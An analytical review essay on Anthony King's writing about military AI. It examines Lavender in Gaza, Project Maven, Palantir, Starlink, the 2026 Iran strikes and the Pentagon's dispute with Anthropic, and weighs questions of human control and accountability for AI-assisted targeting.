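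Six Israeli intelligence officers described the AI system Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They did this although they knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

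The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military's account and the officers' account could both be partly true, because officers under pressure may rush checks that the army requires them to do carefully. The officers are anonymous and can't be cross-examined, but they were describing their own conduct unfavorably, which is some reason to believe them.

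An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour. Twenty seconds is enough time to notice a woman's name on the list, but not to reread the intercepts or ask whether a man has lent his phone to his cousin. If targeting works like this, King's statement that people make the final decision is true in law, but in practice their approval adds almost nothing to the software's output.

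Lindsay thinks that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths than any tendency to trust the machine. Abraham's sources support him, saying that commanders had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. People chose that number without any software requiring it, so King is right that the decisive judgements in Gaza were human, although officers made them in advance for thousands of cases at once.

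### The failure of 7 October

King also uses Israel to illustrate the limits of data. In May 2021, Israel used AI and data in a series of strikes on Hamas, a campaign some observers called "the first digital war". On 7 October 2023, hundreds of Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and abducted more than 200. Israel had failed to prevent the attack despite its sensors, intercepts, imagery and human sources, and King writes that "AI did not help Israel at all".

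King concludes that AI is only as good as its data, that an enemy can corrupt the data, and that humans therefore remain essential. The first two points are sound, but the attack is an awkward example for the third, because King also mentions that Egypt had warned Israel days earlier. If so, the Israelis had at least some of the evidence they needed, and human judgement was part of the problem because people failed to act on it.

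Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American agencies foresaw the attack and warned of it publicly, but Jones notes that they also expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. They could see the troops and had penetrated the Russian leadership, but they misjudged how well each side would fight. Software is good at counting tanks, but estimating whether people will fight, or whether an enemy would dare to attack at all, is much harder. More data of the same kind may only make analysts more confident in a wrong assumption.

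### Bakhmut and the slow campaign

King argues that faster strikes produce slower campaigns, although many military writers expect AI to speed up war. His example is the battle for Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine, from July 2022 to May 2023. Roy sets out the reasoning in a review in StrategyPage. Drones and other sensors make the battlefield transparent, so a unit that moves soon comes under accurate fire. Before even a small formation can advance, its side must destroy the enemy's sensors and guns in a long duel. Both armies therefore dig in and wear each other down. Roy compares the battle with Verdun in 1916 and Stalingrad in 1942–43.

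The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison with Verdun and Stalingrad weakens the argument, because artillery, trenches and a ruined city were enough to cause attrition in those battles without AI.

Bakhmut had all three, along with a Russian mercenary force, the Wagner Group, which sent recruited convicts forward in repeated assaults with heavy losses, and two governments that valued the city more than its military importance seemed to justify. Politics still mattered after the city fell. According to The New York Times, President Zelensky backed a commander who committed large numbers of troops to a futile attempt to retake Bakhmut during the 2023 counteroffensive, which undermined the plan the allies had made in Wiesbaden.

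Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive is an even bigger problem for King's argument. In September 2022, during the battle for Bakhmut, Ukrainian forces broke through thinly held Russian lines in the Kharkiv region and retook a large area within days. Jones writes that American intelligence on Russian weaknesses helped them plan the offensive. The same armies were fighting with much of the same surveillance as at Bakhmut, but this campaign was fast because the Russian defenders were too few and unprepared. Good surveillance seems to slow an attack on a strong, alert defender and speed up an attack on a weak one. Surveillance probably contributed to the stalemate at Bakhmut, but King overstates its role.

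### Iran in 2026

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Lindsay cites in his article for Georgia Tech. They used Palantir's targeting system, Maven, together with Anthropic's language model, Claude. Maven picks out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence. Claude helps planners sort the information and decide which targets to hit and in what order. Lindsay writes that people still made the decisions.

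A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each because many were working at the same time. Planners had also probably studied fixed targets such as airfields long before the war, so the total doesn't show how much the AI sped up the work. Lindsay credits decades of practice in gathering intelligence, coordinating forces and assessing damage, and says that AI works in targeting only because so many people keep it running. Given his earlier work on human judgement, he was likely to see Iran that way, but his description fits what King found in Wiesbaden.

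Lindsay writes that, on the available evidence, a Tomahawk cruise missile fired during the campaign hit a girls' school next to an Iranian naval base and killed about 175 people, most of them pupils. He suggests that an American intelligence failure could have been the cause, but doesn't say whether Maven or Claude had any part in choosing the target. He notes that American forces made similar mistakes without modern AI, as when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But a headquarters that can process many more targets in a day can also make many more mistakes, unless it checks each target as carefully as before.

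The Iran case strongly supports King's view that armed forces use AI mainly for intelligence and targeting, but it fits less well with his division of labour between software and people. He describes software in Wiesbaden helping to work out where the Russians were. For Iran, planners also used a language model to help set priorities, and ranking targets takes the kind of judgement that King reserves for commanders. Commanders may well have exercised that judgement, but an officer who starts from a ranked list is likely to change only a few entries.

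## Interviews and company records: the military-tech complex and its critics

King's phrase "military-tech complex" echoes President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning that a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and arms manufacturers threatened democracy. King thinks armed forces and defence ministries are now forming a comparable alliance with software companies, and his publisher expects it to rival the older one in power.

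Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman build weapons to the Pentagon's specifications and deliver them. In *AI At War*, King writes that technology companies supply data, software and computing power, but that "ultimately, they are selling expertise". An army can use a tank without the manufacturer's help, but if the enemy starts hiding its headquarters in barns, someone has to retrain the software that looks for them, and often only the company knows how.

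This contrast is slightly overstated, because modern aircraft also contain a lot of software, and Lockheed Martin still updates the F-35's long after delivery. The bigger change is that some of the software engineers King describes work in the headquarters that picks the targets, whereas an aircraft company's technicians work mostly in hangars.

King also calls the alliance a "digital triangle", which a review in India's World explains as technology companies, armed forces and defence ministries. American political scientists have long used "iron triangle" to describe a similar arrangement among Congress, the Pentagon and contractors. King's version leaves out the legislature, although Eisenhower worried about the military-industrial complex's effect on democracy.

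### Project Maven and the Google protest

King's main example of the new way of buying is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had the idea of using AI to search the footage. One of his colleagues paid a startup $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The model impressed Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017.

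The Pentagon usually took seven to ten years to buy something. According to King, Work instead gave companies 90 days to show that their software was useful, then extended or ended their contracts. He also declassified drone footage so they could train their models on it. By July the software could detect 38 classes of object, and by the end of the year American forces were using it against Islamic State.

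Manson's history is less flattering. As Kraus tells it, special forces in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They began to benefit from the software only with help from a Maven contractor. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. This history supports King's argument better than his own account does, because the software was of little use until someone who understood it worked with the soldiers.

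Google was one of the early contractors, and many of its employees protested when they found out. King dates the protest to 2017, but it took place in 2018. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. The protest achieved less than it seemed to at the time. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them. The work stopped only when Apple bought that company in early 2020.

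Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI at the start of 2024 and had changed course within a year. The article attributes the change to the prospect of Pentagon money.

The Pentagon also learned to buy faster. According to King, its Defense Innovation Unit, which deals with Silicon Valley, offered contracts in 26 days and signed up 120 "non-traditional" companies in its first five years. These figures show that the Pentagon can sign contracts quickly, but not how much of the software soldiers used. King also credits the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure with reforming the system, which is an odd choice because it was a cloud-computing contract that the Pentagon cancelled in 2021 after a long legal fight.

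The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, as Kraus notes, and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. King would have expected the spending on command and control. The $54 billion is harder to reconcile with his view that autonomy is a secondary concern, although it also covers drones that people fly.

### How special forces brought in Palantir

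King discusses Palantir more than any other company. The investor Peter Thiel and others founded it in 2003, and it began selling software directly to American units in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009. King writes in *Digital Targeting* that special forces were its first military buyers, in 2010, and that by 2011 more than three dozen special forces and Marine units were using it. The army, which had its own system, refused requests for Palantir from at least 17 brigades over the next three years.

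Special forces made good first customers because they had money, more freedom to spend it and a problem that suited the software. They were hunting networks of people, and the clues were scattered across many databases. Kraus gives an example from Afghanistan, where Cukor helped introduce Palantir in 2011. The software combined records and showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

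King then follows the officers' careers. Erik Kurilla and Christopher Donahue both served in special forces, saw what data could do there, and later commanded XVIII Airborne Corps. Kurilla told senior officers, "I have seen what it can do. We are never going back." King explains well how the new method spread because the people who liked it were promoted. We could not have learned this from a description of the technology.

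King also rejects Thiel's claim that Palantir was essential in finding Osama bin Laden. But he underrates how much the company owed to the Pentagon. According to Kraus, Palantir's Pentagon business seemed to be winding down until 2018, when Cukor asked it and others to build a single platform for Maven's video and detections. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System, and one member of the project said Maven "brought Palantir back to life".

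### Officers and engineers in one headquarters

Many armed forces describe their plans for AI as "human-machine teaming". King thinks the phrase is misleading because it treats a tool as a colleague. He draws on Karl Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which people see a product as having powers of its own and forget the labour behind it. Software that finds a Russian headquarters depends on people who cleaned the data, wrote the model and fixed it when it misclassified farm equipment as launchers. Their work may be overlooked because an officer and a machine appear to have found the headquarters together. King therefore prefers "military-tech teaming", meaning officers and civilian technologists working together.

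King's best example is XVIII Airborne Corps. In his account, Donahue set up a data cell of soldiers and civilians, and in 2022 he hired Jared Summers, previously the chief technical and data officer at Exxon, as the corps' chief technology officer. Even so, the corps lacked the expertise to organise all its data and write the algorithms, so it relied on Palantir. King's book describes Palantir contractors deployed forward with the corps as part of Task Force Dragon, the corps' team supporting Ukraine.

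Manson has since provided better evidence than King had that AI helped this team find targets. According to Kraus, the corps had been testing Maven for targeting since 2020. On some days in 2022 it used Maven to pass 70 possible targets to the Ukrainians, and its record was 267 in a day, or about one every five minutes around the clock. A large staff could plausibly check targets at that rate but could hardly have found them by searching images by hand.

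At King's book launch in London, Simona Soare, who had run experiments and simulations with armed forces, challenged his idea of AI as a tool. According to the University of Exeter, she suggested that AI might soon filter so much information that it would shape or even determine how a commander thinks. If a general sees only the ten reports that software has picked out of ten thousand, the software has influenced the decision, whether or not anyone calls it a teammate. King's new term usefully draws attention to the engineers, but it doesn't resolve Soare's objection.

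### What insiders tell and what they leave out

Interviews are the right way to study such arrangements, because contracts and organisation charts seldom record who solved a problem or who got in the way. In Liverpool, for example, the NHS at first didn't want to share its data with the army. King learned that close relations between Brigadier Fossey and Iain Buchan, the professor who led the design of the city's health-data system, helped to overcome this reluctance. But people who have succeeded together tend to remember the cooperation more than the friction, and this may have shaped Buchan's recollection that "it felt like one team".

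King's evidence on XVIII Airborne Corps is thinner. *Digital Targeting* cites only one interview about it, with an unnamed lieutenant general in the US Air Force. King's praise for Summers comes from the corps' own report on the award it gave Summers when he left, in which Donahue called him "exactly the right person". Donahue was unlikely to criticize the data cell on such an occasion, so his praise is weak evidence of its value. Donahue also called Summers "our first Chief Technology Officer", although King names Schuyler Moore as Summers's predecessor. King may have mixed up two headquarters, since Moore held that title at US Central Command, which Kurilla took over in 2022.

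Manson faced the same difficulty, and Kraus wonders whether the project's leaders sometimes gave her a curated view. But she did hundreds of interviews and gathered some very unflattering material. When asked why they wanted to work at Maven, one job applicant answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population", and got an offer. King's two articles contain little material like this.

She also interviewed Donahue, who disagrees with King about the future. "Ultimately all this stuff will become automated," he told her, and he agreed that Maven was a weapons system. Another officer described rapidly approving the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Donahue's forecast could be wrong, but King asks readers to trust practitioners over theorists, and the commander in his best example agrees with the theorists about automation.

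### Civilians in the kill chain

In *Digital Targeting*, King writes that civilian contractors "were being integrated into the kill chain", the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. He worries that this may undermine the norms and laws of war.

Suppose an engineer in Wiesbaden changes a setting so that the software flags more radio antennas as possible headquarters, and an hour later Ukrainian gunners hit one of the flagged sites. Civilians lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the engineer did so, because several other people acted between the change and the strike. If the site turns out to be a hospital, military law clearly covers an officer who approved the target, but the engineer's legal responsibility is much less clear.

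Yossi Goldberg, an experienced software developer, complains in his review for an Israeli military journal that King raises such questions without settling them. Goldberg also asks whether an army can rely on civilian developers as it does on soldiers. Nimra Javed, reviewing the book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, credits King with noticing these workers' precarious position and calls for more research on the law and ethics of their involvement.

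### Dependence on companies and the case of Starlink

A company can also withdraw its product. Goldberg gives the example of Microsoft, which in 2025 cut off some of the cloud services used by Israel's intelligence Unit 8200. King regards Israel as a model of close cooperation between the military and tech companies, partly because conscription sends future engineers through the army. Goldberg wonders whether political divisions in Israel might lead Israeli companies to refuse military work.

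Goldberg nevertheless expects the dependence to fade. Operating systems once needed specialists, but after 20 years they are stable enough for armies to maintain on their own. He thinks AI will mature similarly and that developers will lose their leverage. This seems likely for mature software, such as programs that pick out vehicles in drone footage. It seems less likely for large language models, because the best ones change every few months and only a few companies have the data centres to train them.

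King's main example of company influence on strategy is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine came to depend on it after a Russian cyberattack disrupted another satellite network at the start of the invasion. In 2022, Ukraine wanted to use naval drones to attack the Russian fleet near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. By his own account, Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on coverage in the area because he thought SpaceX would become complicit in a major act of war. Goldberg's claim that Musk closed down communications for Ukraine's whole army is an exaggeration.

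The true version is still serious, because Musk, a businessman whom no Ukrainian had elected, decided whether an attack could go ahead. King calls this the quasi-privatisation of strategy, and Roy writes in his review that "tech princes" like Musk are becoming actors in strategy. But Starlink is a weak example of how AI has changed war. Musk's power came from owning thousands of satellites that nobody else could quickly replace. He didn't need engineers in a Ukrainian headquarters, and he would have had the same power if machine learning didn't exist.

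### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its technology. Its model Claude entered federal contracting in 2024, and the company won its first direct Pentagon contract in 2025, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Drawing on a federal appeals court's opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

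In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. According to MeriTalk, the label also bars contractors from using Claude on defence work.

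The case went to two courts because, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, Hegseth had made separate designations under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one of them in March and set it aside on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other, weighing a financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for it, so Claude remained shut out despite the California ruling.

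Each side has a reasonable argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system creates operational uncertainty. An officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for the supplier's lawyers. According to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Anthropic replies that the government punished it for disagreeing and that every contractor with unwelcome views should worry.

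The Pentagon could also have wound down the contract through ordinary procurement channels, but it used a rarely invoked security law instead, as the Yale Journal on Regulation points out. Officials had talked of applying the Defense Production Act, which the government uses to secure goods it considers essential. An unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the customer can't do without it, so calling a product both essential and a threat is less contradictory than it looks.

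Both sides had power in the dispute, but the state had more. Anthropic could refuse terms that the Pentagon badly wanted, and the allowance of up to 180 days for removal suggests that Claude was not easy to replace. But the government could shut the company out, and other companies, including Google, as Kraus notes, were more willing to accept its terms. Musk had more leverage in 2022 because Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink. King's fear of company influence is therefore most justified where one firm controls something that its rivals can't match.

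The dispute also bears on King's claim about autonomous weapons. American forces used Claude in their attack on Iran for intelligence and targeting, the work King considers most important. Yet the Pentagon was prepared to lose Claude rather than accept a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. It may have been defending a principle about who gives the orders, but it clearly wants to keep the option of waging such warfare.

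### Who answers for a strike

Most reviewers accept King's description of the complex and criticise what he leaves out. In Foreign Affairs, the strategist Lawrence Freedman called it "refreshing" to find a book "grounded in current military practices". The abstract of his review highlights companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose global commercial interests complicate their relations with the armed forces. In a Survival review quoted by King's publisher, Franz-Stefan Gady praised King for judging military AI by whether institutions can use it well. Jack Watling of RUSI places King at the "conservative end" of views on how far AI will change war and finds the book's true value in its account of industry. Watling's comment is a promotional endorsement, so it should count for less than a review.

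The main criticism is about responsibility. Jacobin's reviewer, Ioannis Kalpouzos, argues that corporate software is reshaping war while armies keep just enough procedural "human control" to deflect blame. If a programmer sets a threshold, an analyst passes on a list, and an officer clicks "accept", each can blame someone else when the strike kills a family. Kalpouzos finds that King offers few "normative positions". The idea of military-tech teaming makes this omission more obvious, because it attributes the action to a whole team without saying which member should answer for it.

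Alnajar makes a similar complaint in the Journal of Peace Research. King mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, only once and never applies it to his own cases. He does say that when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is not the same as exercising meaningful oversight, and gives the example of Lavender, which produced 428 targets a day according to the book.

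In *Digital Targeting*, King told other scholars that their ethical debate about autonomous weapons "may be misdirected" and that the new partnership raises a more pressing question. He therefore cannot fairly answer his reviewers by saying that he is a sociologist and that describing the arrangement comes before judging it. He does not appear to have replied to them in print.

Roy agrees with King about the near future but calls the "long future" of military AI unknown territory. He also reports that King favours "combined human-machine teams", an idea King rejects, which suggests that the new term has not caught on even among sympathetic readers. King limits his predictions to the period before the mid-2030s, but the institutions he describes will probably last longer than that. An army with data cells, fast contracts and engineers in its headquarters has most of what it would need to automate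 more of the work, so the complex that King presents as the alternative to autonomous war may eventually lead to it.
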